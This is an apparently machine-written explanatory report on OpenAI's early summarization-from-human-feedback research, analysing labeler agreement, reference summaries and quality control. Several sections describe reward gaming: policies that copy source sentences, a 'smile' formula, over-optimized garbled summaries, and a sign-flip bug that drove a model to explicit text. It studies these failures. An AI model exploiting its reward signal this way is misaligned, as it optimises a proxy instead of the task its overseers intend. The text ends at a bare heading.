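# Labeler training and researcher–labeler agreement in OpenAI's early work on summarization from human feedback

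## How paid comparisons train a model to summarize

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. It suits tasks such as summarization, where people can recognize a good result more easily than they can define one. OpenAI, the American company that later released ChatGPT, applied the method to summaries from 2019 and to general instruction-following in its 2022 InstructGPT project. For each project, the company paid people, known as labelers, to say which of several model outputs was best.

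The labelers and researchers did not always want the same things from a summary. In 2019 the labelers favored summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, and the models learned to copy. From 2020 on, OpenAI tested and trained its labelers, talked with them while they worked, and measured how often they agreed with the researchers. The projects are relevant to anyone who pays for labels and has to choose between buying more carefully made judgments and buying a larger number of them.

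In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does, and the system learns by trial and error to raise its score. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that systems often find ways to score well that the designer never intended. They trace the alternative of inferring the goal from people's preferences between behaviors to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011.

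The usual formula for scoring summaries is ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared ROUGE scores with labelers' choices. When both summaries in a pair came from models trained only to imitate human summaries, the one labelers preferred had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. When both came from a model trained on human feedback, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

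### One post, from first draft to trained model

OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, a web page about the 2020 study, includes a Reddit post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose. He surfs, snowboards and does flips off bridges, and he asks whether it is too late to start gymnastics.

The process begins with a language model, called the policy, that can already produce some sort of summary. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) mostly started from a version of GPT-2 trained to predict internet text, with no special training in summaries. Stiennon and colleagues started from larger models and first trained them to imitate summaries written by Reddit users.

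The policy then generates several summaries of the same post. One summary on OpenAI's page is, in effect, the question of whether 28 is too old to start. Another includes the fact that this would be the man's first time and continues, "Is it too late for me given I live in San Jose CA?" The second summary covers more of the post but misstates the man's worry, which is about his age and not his city. A labeler comparing the two would have to decide whether the extra detail makes up for the mistake.

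That decision is a comparison, which is one judgment of which of two or more outputs for the same input is best. Stiennon and colleagues showed labelers two summaries at a time. Ziegler and colleagues showed four, so that labelers could judge more summaries for each post they read. Ziegler's team had earlier tried ratings from 1 to 10, but two good labelers often used the scale differently, and scores drifted as the policy changed.

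Labelers cannot judge everything the policy generates during training. In the 2020 study the policy went through a million practice summaries, while the whole dataset held 64,832 comparisons. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which summary a labeler would prefer. It takes in a post and a summary and puts out a single number, the score. For two summaries, Stiennon and colleagues trained it to minimize this loss:

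$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_0,\,y_1,\,i)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_{1-i})\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two summaries, and $i$ is 0 or 1, chosen so that $y_i$ is the summary the labeler preferred and $y_{1-i}$ is the other. $D$ is the dataset of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for summary $y$ of post $x$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, which training adjusts. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability, and the logarithm is natural.

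Suppose the labeler picked the summary about age. If the reward model scores both summaries the same, it gives that pick a probability of 0.5, and the loss for the comparison is 0.69. If it scores the age summary 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the San Jose summary 2 points higher, the probability of the labeler's pick is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Confident wrong predictions therefore produce the largest losses. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss. Because the loss depends only on the difference between scores, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. The researchers chose the constant so that the human-written summaries had an average score of 0.

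The four-way choice of 2019 works the same way. The probability of the labeler's pick is $e$ raised to its score, divided by the sum of $e$ raised to each of the four scores. With two options that fraction reduces to the $\sigma$ expression above. (Ziegler and colleagues print their loss without the minus sign, but the aim is still to make the labelers' picks probable.)

The only human judgment in the loss is $i$, the labeler's pick; the researchers' intentions are not part of it. A habit common to many labelers' picks will therefore show up in the scores just as a sound preference would.

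In the last step the policy generates a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, in both studies) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. The full reward has a second term:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

$\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with its current parameters $\phi$, generates summary $y$ for post $x$. $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model generates the same summary. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, the training on human-written summaries. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the policy has made a summary 1,000 times more likely than it was at the start, the logarithm is 6.9. With $\beta$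 at 0.05, the value in the main runs of 2020, the penalty is about 0.35 points.

The average of that logarithm over the policy's own summaries is called the KL divergence, and it measures how far the policy has drifted. It was 18 for the smaller of the two final policies, which gives an average penalty of 0.9 points.

The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on only a narrow range of summaries, and its scores mean little outside that range. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training policies against an earlier reward model with weaker and weaker penalties. As the penalty weakened, labelers liked the summaries better at first and then less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences. A policy with a divergence of about 250 produced a summary of the gymnastics post that begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics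 hobby" and ends in swearing. But the penalty only guards against summaries unlike those the reward model was trained on. It does little about preferences that labelers hold and researchers don't share, because the reward model predicts those preferences correctly.

The 2019 and 2020 studies both used a reward model to train the policy on comparisons. Other methods train the policy directly on comparisons, and Kaufmann and colleagues note renewed interest in them for language models.

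### Reddit posts and news articles

Both studies used the same two collections of text, the CNN/Daily Mail news dataset and a set of summaries gathered from Reddit by a 2017 project. *Not too long do read* (2025), a paper on summarizing scientific articles, says that early research on automatic summaries dealt mainly with news and describes the later Reddit summaries as informal and noisy.

The Reddit dataset is named TL;DR after the abbreviation for "too long; didn't read", which many users put before a short summary of their own post. It contains about 3 million posts. For the 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues reduced it to 123,169 by keeping only posts from forums that a general reader could follow, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). About two thirds of the remaining posts were about relationships.

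Each text in the two datasets comes with a human-written summary, called the reference summary. For Reddit posts, the poster wrote it. For CNN/Daily Mail articles, it consists of the "highlights" that the news sites ran with the article, which were often meant for readers who had already read the headline.

A simple baseline for both is lead-3, the first three sentences of the text. It does well on news because reporters put the main facts first, but it tends to fail on Reddit. In the first three sentences of the gymnastics post, the man says the title covers nearly everything, then lists his sports and his flips off bridges, but does not ask his question.

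Lead-3 is the simplest example of an extractive summary, which is made of sentences copied from the source. An abstractive summary puts the content into new words. A sentence copied whole from an article usually stays true, whereas rewording can introduce errors, as in the San Jose summary. But the article may not contain sentences worth copying, or they may not fit together.

In the 2020 study, labelers rated summaries of news articles on a seven-point scale. They gave lead-3, which is just the first three sentences of the article, an average of 6.23, and the reference summaries 5.54. Part of the gap came from length, since lead-3 ran about 50% longer, but the researchers estimated that at equal length it would still score slightly higher, at 5.68. They suspected a labeling error and checked 143 of the judgments. In 20 of them, the labeler had rated lead-3 at least 3 points higher than the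 reference summary. Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 included information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers had judged reasonably and that the reference summaries were the problem.

### A task without an answer key

Even a better set of references would not settle which summaries are right, because two competent people will summarize the same text differently. A measure based on closeness to one person's summary will unfairly give the other's a lower score. *TLDR* (2020), another paper on scientific summaries, gives this as a reason to collect several references per article, some from the perspective of the article's author and some from that of a peer reviewer.

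Comparisons avoid the need for a model answer, but they can be difficult because, as Ziegler and colleagues point out, each summary usually has some fault and the labeler has to weigh one kind of fault against another. Stiennon and colleagues show a hard case, which they selected from ten where labelers had disagreed. A woman planning her wedding writes that she dreads shopping for a dress because she has no mother to go with, and that she is afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary says she doubts whether to try on dresses at all, which she never said, but it also covers her trouble with the bridal party. The other mentions only the crying and the mother-in-law, so it is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four labelers chose the broad summary and three chose the accurate one.

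The researchers' own judgment served as the standard in these studies. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues routinely labeled outputs themselves to see how a model was doing, but they felt uneasy about publishing the numbers and published them in only one case. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues made their judgment the explicit standard, defining the task as producing summaries that are "as good as possible, according to our judgments". They judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who will read nothing else. They hired labelers because they could not do enough comparisons themselves.

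In this work, a good label is one the researchers would have given. That seems tolerable for summaries, since few people have a stake in how a Reddit post is condensed. OpenAI warns against applying the same standard to tasks where people disagree about what a model should do, and suggests that members of the affected groups should help define good behavior for those tasks.

In 2020, the researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed beforehand, so their shared standard evidently came in part from discussion.

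### Agreement and luck

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same output. Researchers can compute it between a labeler and a researcher, between two labelers, or between two researchers. Comparing the three rates helps distinguish random mistakes from mistakes that many labelers share. The rate between researchers is a natural benchmark for the other two because it measures how often the people who set the task agree with each other.

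In 2019 that rate was about 60%. In 2020, on pairs of summaries from one of the starting models, it was 73%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 2019 figure comes from choices among four summaries, where people picking at random would agree 25% of the time, and the 2020 figure comes from choices between two, where they would agree 50% of the time. The increase therefore doesn't establish that the later team had a much clearer idea of a good summary.

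A simple correction takes the luck out. Let $a$ be the agreement rate and $k$ the number of options. Imagine that two people reliably agree on some share $c$ of the comparisons and match on the rest only by chance, once in $k$ times. Then $a = c + (1-c)/k$, and solving for $c$ gives the chance-corrected agreement:

$$c = \frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Random choice yields 0 and perfect agreement yields 1. For the two groups of researchers the arithmetic is:

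| Study | Options ($k$) | Agreement rate ($a$) | Expected by chance | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 4 | about 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.75 = 0.47 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.23 / 0.50 = 0.46 |

The 13-point gap disappears. Both estimates are also rough, since applying the same formula to the published uncertainties gives a margin of 0.07 or 0.08 either way.

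Even the corrected figures are not fully comparable, because picking the best of four is a harder test of agreement than picking the better of two. Suppose two people both see that two of four summaries are good and two are bad, and each chooses at random between summaries they can't tell apart. If they are asked for the best of the four, they agree half the time, or 0.33 after correcting for chance. If the same people compare every possible pair of those summaries, they agree on all four pairs that match a good summary with a bad one and on half of the other two, which makes 83%, or 0.67 after correction. By that reasoning, the 2019 researchers may have agreed with each other rather more than the 2020 researchers did, though the summaries they judged came from different models, and the 2020 rate leaves out comparisons on which either person was indifferent. The corrected figure is safest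 for comparing groups of people who faced the same kind of choice within one study.

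## Why the 2019 models learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They gave it up to 500 tokens of a news article or Reddit post, added "TL;DR:" and let it write up to 75 more tokens. Each label was a person's choice among four summaries. The team bought these labels through Scale AI, a company that supplies human judgments to AI developers, and trained separate models on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 of them.

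In the main runs, OpenAI's researchers collected labels online, sending the policy's newest summaries to labelers while the policy kept training. They retrained the reward model 19 times during this process, each time on all the labels collected so far. By the end, the models trained on 60,000 labels produced summaries made mostly of whole sentences copied from the source.

### A few lines of instructions

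The written instructions were short and did not cover copying. A good summary of a Reddit post was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. A bad one included information that wasn't in the post. For news articles, a summary was also bad if it contained a quotation that was not verbatim.

The researchers also sent Scale about 100 comparisons they had made themselves, and labelers could have learned things from these that the instructions leave out, possibly including a rule against redundancy. In the body of the paper, the researchers write that they told labelers to penalize redundancy as well as inaccuracy, but the printed instructions don't mention redundancy. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a web page about the study, mentions only accuracy. A rule against redundancy would probably have done little to stop copying, since an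 article's sentences rarely repeat one another.

A labeler who followed these rules had little reason to mark a copied summary down. Copied sentences add no information that isn't in the source, and any quotation inside them is verbatim. A labeler could still mark a copied summary down under the rules about usefulness and important points, but only if the model had picked the wrong sentences.

### What the models produced

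The researchers compared four models. The starting model was GPT-2. The supervised model was GPT-2 trained to imitate the reference summaries. A third model, which this report calls the copying model, was GPT-2 trained on 60,000 labels without that supervised step. The combined model had the supervised training first and was then trained on 60,000 labels.

To measure accuracy, the researchers read summaries of 30 texts from each dataset and checked whether the source supported every statement. They did not publish an accuracy count for the reference summaries.

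| Summaries from | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.7% | 8.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised model | 3.1% | 16.4% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Copying model | 71.0% | 97.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Combined model | 6.0% | 30.4% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Reference summaries | 1.1% | 3.3% | no count | no count |

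The supervised and combined models often swapped names or merged several sentences into one false sentence. With only 30 texts per dataset, small differences in the accuracy columns could be due to chance, but the gap between 26 and 8 is too large for that.

The models copied selectively. On news articles, the copying model's summary began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a tag such as "Fully charged:". On Reddit, the figure fell from 28% to 0.2% for posts that opened with "hi", "okay" or a similar word. The researchers called their models "smart copiers". But the starting model also skipped such openings, so they could not show that the reward model had learned to do more than reward copying.

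For each pair of models, the researchers had three labelers compare the summaries of each of 1,024 texts and took the majority choice. After 60,000 labels and two million practice summaries, the copying model beat the reference summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, and the supervised model on 97% and 80%. Labelers slightly preferred lead-3, the first three sentences of the text, which the copying model beat 45% of the time on Reddit and 40% on news.

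ROUGE gave a different ranking. On the average of three versions of the measure, the supervised model scored higher than the copying model on both datasets, and the combined model scored highest of the four.

### The solar plane

One of the paper's randomly chosen examples is a news article about Solar Impulse 2, an experimental plane flying around the world without fuel. The article's first sentence says that bad weather has held the plane in China. The second says that an overnight stop in Chongqing has turned into two and a half weeks. The pilots' names and the route so far come later.

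The copying model's summary consists of those first two sentences, word for word. It is 50 words long, and the reference summary is 27. The reference covers the attempt to be the first to circle the world without fuel, the delay in China, and the aim of proving the power of renewable energy. It leaves out the weather and the length of the delay. The starting model produced "The plane has been grounded in China for two weeks because of bad weather," which is nearly right but doesn't identify the plane. The combined model produced four reworded sentences about the delay, the attempt, the pilots and the route.

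The paper doesn't report which of these summaries labelers preferred, but a careful labeler could easily have picked the copied one. It is accurate, covers the main event and its cause, and is the quickest to check because both sentences are at the top of the article. To check the combined model's summary, a labeler would have to find the later paragraph on the pilots and compare the details. That summary is nearly right, but it mentions only Oman where the article also lists India and Myanmar. In a case like this, a labeler would pick the copied summary whether they cared about accuracy or speed.

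Copying works less well on some Reddit posts. In one of them, the writer loved the early seasons of a television series and hated the seventh. The reference summary goes through the seasons in turn and ends with the seventh, which "sucked massively". The copying model took the praise near the top of the post and stopped there, so every sentence is true and the point is lost. (The supervised model's whole summary was "10/10 would watch again".)

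Copied sentences don't always stay true either. A post about vote counting gives a made-up example, introduced by "E.g.", in which a machine shows 120 votes and officials report 100. The copying model reproduced the example without the "E.g.", so the summary reads as a report of a real event.

### Accuracy or a shortcut

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The starting model sometimes copied, and its summaries were accurate when it did. The researchers had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but hadn't told them to penalize copying, so the labelers rewarded these summaries and the model copied more. If this is the whole explanation, the labelers did what the researchers had asked.

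The other explanation is that labelers used copying as a shortcut, since it takes much less time to see that a summary repeats the article than to judge whether it is good. OpenAI describes the rule as "if the summary copies, then select it." According to the researchers, online data collection made quality control harder, and they failed to notice and penalize the problem. They inferred the shortcut from the results, mainly because the reference summaries lost even though the researchers considered them accurate and better at capturing the overall message. They had no direct evidence, such as records of how long labelers spent on each comparison.

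A rough calculation shows why accuracy alone can't account for that defeat. Suppose labelers notice every inaccuracy. If only one of two summaries is accurate, they pick it, and otherwise they toss a coin. If a share $a$ of model A's summaries is accurate and a share $b$ of model B's, then

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

The table applies this to the copying model, using the researchers' accuracy counts. There are no counts for lead-3 or the reference summaries, so all of those summaries are assumed to be accurate.

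| Copying model against | Reddit, predicted | Reddit, actual | News, predicted | News, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83% | 96% | 88% | 91% |
| Supervised model | 80% | 97% | 67% | 80% |
| Combined model | 75% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| Lead-3 | 43% | 45% | 48% | 40% |
| Reference summaries | 43% | 96% | 48% | 84% |

Accuracy explains most of the copying model's advantage over the other three models, though its actual win rates are 3 to 17 points higher than predicted and the counts behind the predictions are small. The prediction is also fairly close for lead-3, but it is far off for the reference summaries. If labelers cared only about accuracy, 71% of the news references would have to be inaccurate for them to lose as often as they did. On Reddit, the copying model would win only 93% of the time even if every reference were inaccurate, and it actually won 96%.

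So labelers preferred copied text to the reference summaries for some reason besides accuracy. The shortcut would explain the last two rows, because a labeler who picks whichever summary is copied will nearly always reject a reference summary and will have no strong preference between the copying model and lead-3. But the calculation doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the reference summaries were poor.

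### How training turned a preference into a habit

Training would have had the same effect whether labelers preferred copying for its accuracy or its convenience. The starting model copied about one news sentence in 12, and labelers tended to pick a copied summary when one appeared among the four options. The reward model learned only from these picks, so it scored copying higher and the policy copied more.

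Online collection increased the copying further, because later comparisons came from a policy that already copied more. Once all four summaries were copies, even a labeler who disliked copying could only choose the one that copied the best sentences. The exceptions were the comparisons that the researchers used to track progress, in which two of the four summaries came from the starting model.

A small preference is enough to start this process. Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the policy that would result if training against a fixed score worked perfectly:

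$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) \propto \rho(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\rho(y\mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of producing summary $y$, and $\propto$ means "proportional to". As before, $r$ is the score and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drift.

Suppose the starting model copies one news summary in 12, and suppose copying raises the score by 0.5. That is a modest amount, because the researchers scaled the scores to give the starting model's summaries a standard deviation of 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value they used for news, a copied summary becomes $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely relative to a reworded one. Copied summaries would go from 8% of the output to 93%. If copying raised the score by only 0.25, they would still reach 53%. (The two score differences are invented for illustration. Real training also falls short of the formula: in a test with a smaller model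 and an artificial score, the policy was still well below the optimum after two million practice texts.)

This explanation doesn't fit the combined model well. That model began from the supervised model, which copied 16% of its news sentences, twice the starting model's rate. By the formula, it should have ended up copying even more than the copying model, but it copied 30% of its sentences and the copying model 98%. One possible reason is that the formula applies to whole summaries. A model that has learned to imitate reference summaries may copy an occasional sentence but hardly ever a whole summary, so training would have few fully copied summaries to reinforce. This is a guess, and the paper doesn't discuss it.

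How much the models copied therefore depended on their starting point as well as on the labelers. The 2020 policies all started from supervised models, so they might well have copied less even with the 2019 labelers.

### Whether the reference summaries were poor

The copying model cannot have learned to copy from the reference summaries, because they played no part in its training. Its labelers compared summaries written by models. The main evidence for the shortcut explanation is that labelers rejected the references, but if the references really were worse, there is less need for a shortcut to explain the rejection.

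Many of the Reddit reference summaries were very short. *TL;DR*, the 2017 paper by Völske, Potthast and colleagues that introduced the dataset, gives a median length of 22 words for summaries of top-level posts and 15 for summaries of comments. Ziegler and colleagues set up training so that a summary had to end at a line break between its 55th and 75th token. The 50-word solar-plane summary is consistent with that range. The copying model's summaries would therefore typically have been more than twice as long as the references, and the instructions gave labelers no reason to prefer a short summary.

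*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) warns that labelers may consistently prefer longer summaries if they value information over concision. Stiennon and colleagues found that adjusting for length lowered their models' win rate against reference summaries by about 5 points, even though they had already filtered out very short and very long references. The 2019 study had no such filter, so length may have had a larger effect there, but nobody has measured it.

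Some Reddit references were also not really summaries. Völske and colleagues observed that users write a TL;DR for various purposes, such as asking a question or passing judgment. One of their examples is a post about packing a travel coffee kit, with the TL;DR "What grinder would you recommend that fits in AeroPress?" That is a sensible way to end a post, but it does poorly under instructions that ask for the important points in a form that makes sense on its own. Webis (2019), the research group behind the dataset, lists the lack of tight control over summary types among the dataset's features. One of the three Reddit examples in the 2019 paper is a long post about a musician whose songs bring the writer close to tears. A labeler could reject its reference summary, "Emma music gud yes very love magic", without relying on a shortcut.

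The 500-token limit could have made good news references look bad. The news sites wrote their highlights for the complete article, but labelers saw only the beginning of a long one. A true fact from further down would have looked invented, and labelers had instructions to penalize invented information. How often this happened is unknown. Even if the references were accurate, the lead-3 result on news is not clear evidence of careless labeling, because the researchers checked a similar result in 2020 and agreed with the labelers.

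The Reddit result is harder to defend. In 2019, labelers preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries on 97% of Reddit posts. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues reported that labelers rated simple extractive baselines poorly on Reddit posts. The later study had better-trained labelers, but it also had longer references and a narrower choice of posts, so it's unclear which of these made the difference. Still, the opening of a Reddit post is often a poor summary of it, and the 2019 labelers apparently didn't penalize it for that. The researchers also agreed with each other on Reddit comparisons much more often than they agreed with labelers.

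None of the 2019 comparisons separates the shortcut from the other explanations. The combined model's summaries had to meet the same length rule as the copying model's, but they were much less accurate. The researchers considered the references accurate, but the references were short and sometimes poor. No test compared a copied summary with an accurate rewording of the same length. Without that test, the most likely explanation is that accuracy was enough to start the copying, and that some labelers also used the shortcut, at least on Reddit. On news, the references may have lost mostly because they were weak.

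### Two tasks that needed only 5,000 labels

The same researchers, using the same method and labeling company, had much less trouble with two text-continuation tasks than with summarization. The policy received a short passage from a novel and continued it for about a sentence. Labelers picked the most positive and happy of four continuations for one task, and the most vividly descriptive for the other. They preferred continuations from a model trained on 5,000 labels to the starting model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Models trained on 20,000 labels did about as well, and online collection did not improve the results.

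Ziegler and colleagues suggest that language models may need few labels here because they already pick up sentiment from ordinary text. The labeler's job is also easier, since there is no article to read or fact to check, and a quick impression of whether a sentence is happy is usually correct. Hurried and careful labelers should therefore mostly agree, which was not the case for summaries.

The happiness model also learned a simple formula, which was to mention a smile. Seven of its nine continuations printed in the paper contain one, compared with none of the starting model's nine. In one passage, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, and in all three of the happiness model's continuations the person behind it smiles at them. This formula is about as crude as copying the top of a news article, but it produced the happy text the researchers had asked for.

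An accident during this work showed how strongly one instruction to labelers could affect a model. The researchers had told labelers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low. A coding error then reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy trained toward whatever the reward model scored lowest. The same error reversed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept the text fluent. While the researchers slept, the model learned to produce only sexually explicit text, even from innocent openings. The labelers had evidently applied the instruction well enough for the reward model to learn it.

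An instruction to penalize copying might have worked just as well. But the combined model mostly used its own words, and only 11 of its 30 Reddit summaries were accurate. With models of that quality, labelers who followed the instruction would often have had to reject a true summary in favor of a false one.

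## How the 2019 labels were checked and how far they differed from the authors' judgments

Scale AI tested its labelers throughout the 2019 project, but they still rewarded copying. Scale had to build part of the test for this project because its usual checks were too slow. On most projects, it has several people work on each task, grades each person against the finished result, and holds back completed batches to redo doubtful work. *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week*, Scale's blog post about the project, explains that OpenAI needed about 5,000 labels an hour, each within 30 minutes, so Scale had to return each label as soon as one person had made it.

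### Test items made by agreement

Scale relied on test items, which are tasks with a known answer, rather than having people check each other's work. Its staff normally made these items by hand, but for this project they had trouble finding tasks whose answer was certain, so the company automated the process.

First, a few trusted labelers learned the task from OpenAI's description and labeled many tasks made from the starting model's outputs. When nearly all the trusted labelers who saw a task chose the same answer, the task became a test item with that answer marked as correct. Once Scale AI had enough test items, it opened the project to a much larger group of freelancers and mixed the items into their ordinary work. It continually estimated each freelancer's reliability, gave more test items to anyone whose work seemed to be slipping, and removed those who did badly. Scale was using this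 system for all its language projects by the time it published its account in November 2019.

Ziegler and colleagues count only the labels they used, not the answers to test items or the discarded work of people who failed the tests. They write that these extra labels can easily outnumber the used ones in a short training run, but that the overhead was modest in their longer runs.

Scale AI kept only tasks on which people agreed, so the test items were easier than the real work. Scale acknowledges this but considered it acceptable because it wanted to remove people who were guessing or unqualified while allowing honest differences in taste.

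In the task of picking the most vividly descriptive of four continuations, the right answer was usually the longest, so a labeler could still pass the test by always choosing the longest option, and could earn far more that way than by reading all four. Scale noticed when an audit showed a drop in quality and the average time per task fell. It then added test items in which the longest option was wrong and gave them extra weight. OpenAI's instructions may have contributed to the problem, because they told labelers to judge the quantity of physical detail as well as its vividness, and longer continuations have room for more detail.

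Scale could fix this because its staff knew that the longest option was sometimes wrong. A shortcut that the trusted labelers shared would have been harder to catch, because their picks counted as the right answers. Suppose one of four summaries is copied from the post and the trusted labelers all choose it because it is quick to check. A freelancer who reads the whole post and prefers a reworded summary would fail the item, while one who only looks for copied text would pass. The agreement rule could even favor such items, since people who follow the same simple rule agree more often than people who weigh several faults. This is an inference from how the system worked. Neither company has published the test items for summaries or described how the trusted labelers chose.

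Choosing test items by computer wouldn't necessarily help. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) select the comparisons for which an existing reward model's predictions are most certain. But a reward model that had learned to favor copying would also predict with high certainty that copied summaries were better. They suggest that human experts could make the final selection, which would help if those experts shared the researchers' standard.

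Scale checked its labelers every day by giving them a small sample that OpenAI's researchers had already labeled, and it set an alert for low quality. Scale's post covers only the continuation tasks and doesn't report how closely the labelers matched the researchers. The only published evidence of their agreement is a table in an appendix to the 2019 paper.

### How often people agreed

The researchers made these measurements after collecting the labels. Each query was a text with four outputs to choose from, and throughout the project five different labelers answered each query in a 5% subset. For two tasks, happy continuations (which the paper calls sentiment) and Reddit summaries, two of the researchers labeled each of 100 of these repeated queries. All outputs in this check came from the starting model, before any training on labels.

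| Chance of picking the same output | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two random picks | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two researchers | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

The larger margins are about the size of one standard error for 100 queries. At 62% agreement, for example, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.62 \times 0.38 / 100}$, or about 5 points.

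On Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with labelers 23 points less often than with each other, a gap too large to be sampling error. After correcting for matches expected by chance, agreement was 0.17 between researchers and labelers and 0.48 among researchers. The labelers agreed with each other 8 points more often than with the researchers. This could mean that the labelers shared a preference the researchers lacked, but it could also be sampling error, since the two rates have margins of error of 5 and 2 points.

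The preference, if there was one, can't have been mainly for copying. The starting model copied fewer than 4% of its sentences on Reddit, so most of these queries would have contained little or no copied text. The labelers and researchers must also have disagreed about other things, which the paper doesn't analyze.

Two labelers agreed only 38% of the time on the sentiment task, less often than on summaries. This is surprisingly low, given that 5,000 labels were enough to train a good model on the task. Several of the four continuations may often have been about equally happy, which would have made the choice between them nearly random. Disagreement of that sort does little harm because it doesn't push the model in any particular direction.

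The table also leaves out the labels that matter most for explaining the copying, namely those for news, where the model copied nearly everything, and those for outputs from a policy that had already begun to copy.

The main text of the paper contradicts the table. Ziegler and colleagues write that they agreed with labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries, but the table gives those as the rates between two labelers. They don't explain the difference. The table is more likely to be correct, since it lists all the rates together and explains how they were measured, and someone writing the main text could easily have copied the figures from the wrong row. According to the main text, labelers agreed with the researchers more often on summaries than on sentiment, while the table shows the reverse. Either way, the researchers agreed with labelers much less than with each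 other, and Stiennon and colleagues later described the agreement in the 2019 study as low.

### Checking labels while the policy trained

Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with quality to online collection. They set a schedule for how many labels they wanted before each practice output:

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of labels collected before the policy starts training, $N$ is the final number of labels, and $n$ is the number of practice outputs the policy has produced so far, out of a total $N_\pi$ of 2 million. If the labels fell behind schedule, training paused. Most of the labeling happens early, and by the halfway point of training ($n/N_\pi = 0.5$) labelers have supplied 75% of the labels that come after the initial batch.

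This left little time to catch mistakes. Scale judged labelers as they worked, so by the time it identified a poor one, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's labels. A problem common to many labelers could do more damage. At 5,000 labels an hour, a problem that took three hours to notice would affect 15,000 labels, a quarter of the total in the largest runs. The researchers often noticed drops in quality only after a run had finished, sometimes well after.

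The test items also became less useful as the policy changed. At first they looked just like the real tasks, because both showed the starting model's outputs. By the end of the news run, the policy copied nearly every sentence, while the test items still showed outputs from a model that copied about one in 12. A labeler could have learned to recognize the test items and take care only with those. There's no evidence that anyone did, but even an honest labeler's score would have become a weaker measure of their work on the real tasks.

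An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports the concern about recognizable tests. They gave 90 people comparisons to label and mixed in one of two kinds of test item, which either looked like ordinary comparisons or contained an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. People who got every test item right and people who missed at least one differed more in accuracy on the remaining comparisons when the test items looked ordinary. But an explicit instruction is much easier to spot than an outdated summary, so the effect in OpenAI's project may have been smaller.

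OpenAI accepted these difficulties because online collection seemed to produce better summaries than offline collection, in which labelers judge only the starting model's outputs and finish before the policy begins training. In the results table, the online model beat the offline model on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles when each was trained with 60,000 labels. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. The comparison used 1,024 posts, so the standard error is about 1.5 points and the two Reddit figures probably come from different sets of judgments, but OpenAI doesn't explain the source of the 71%.

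Either figure favors online collection, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The researchers compared single training runs, and they warn that results varied considerably from run to run. In the same table, the model trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000 on 60% of Reddit posts, which is hard to explain except as noise. However, when the researchers read the offline model's summaries, they found that they were often inaccurate.

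The comparison also doesn't measure what slower, more careful checking would have achieved. Ziegler and colleagues had expected to need online collection, so they collected the offline labels under the same demand for speed.

### Judging a model with the labelers who trained it

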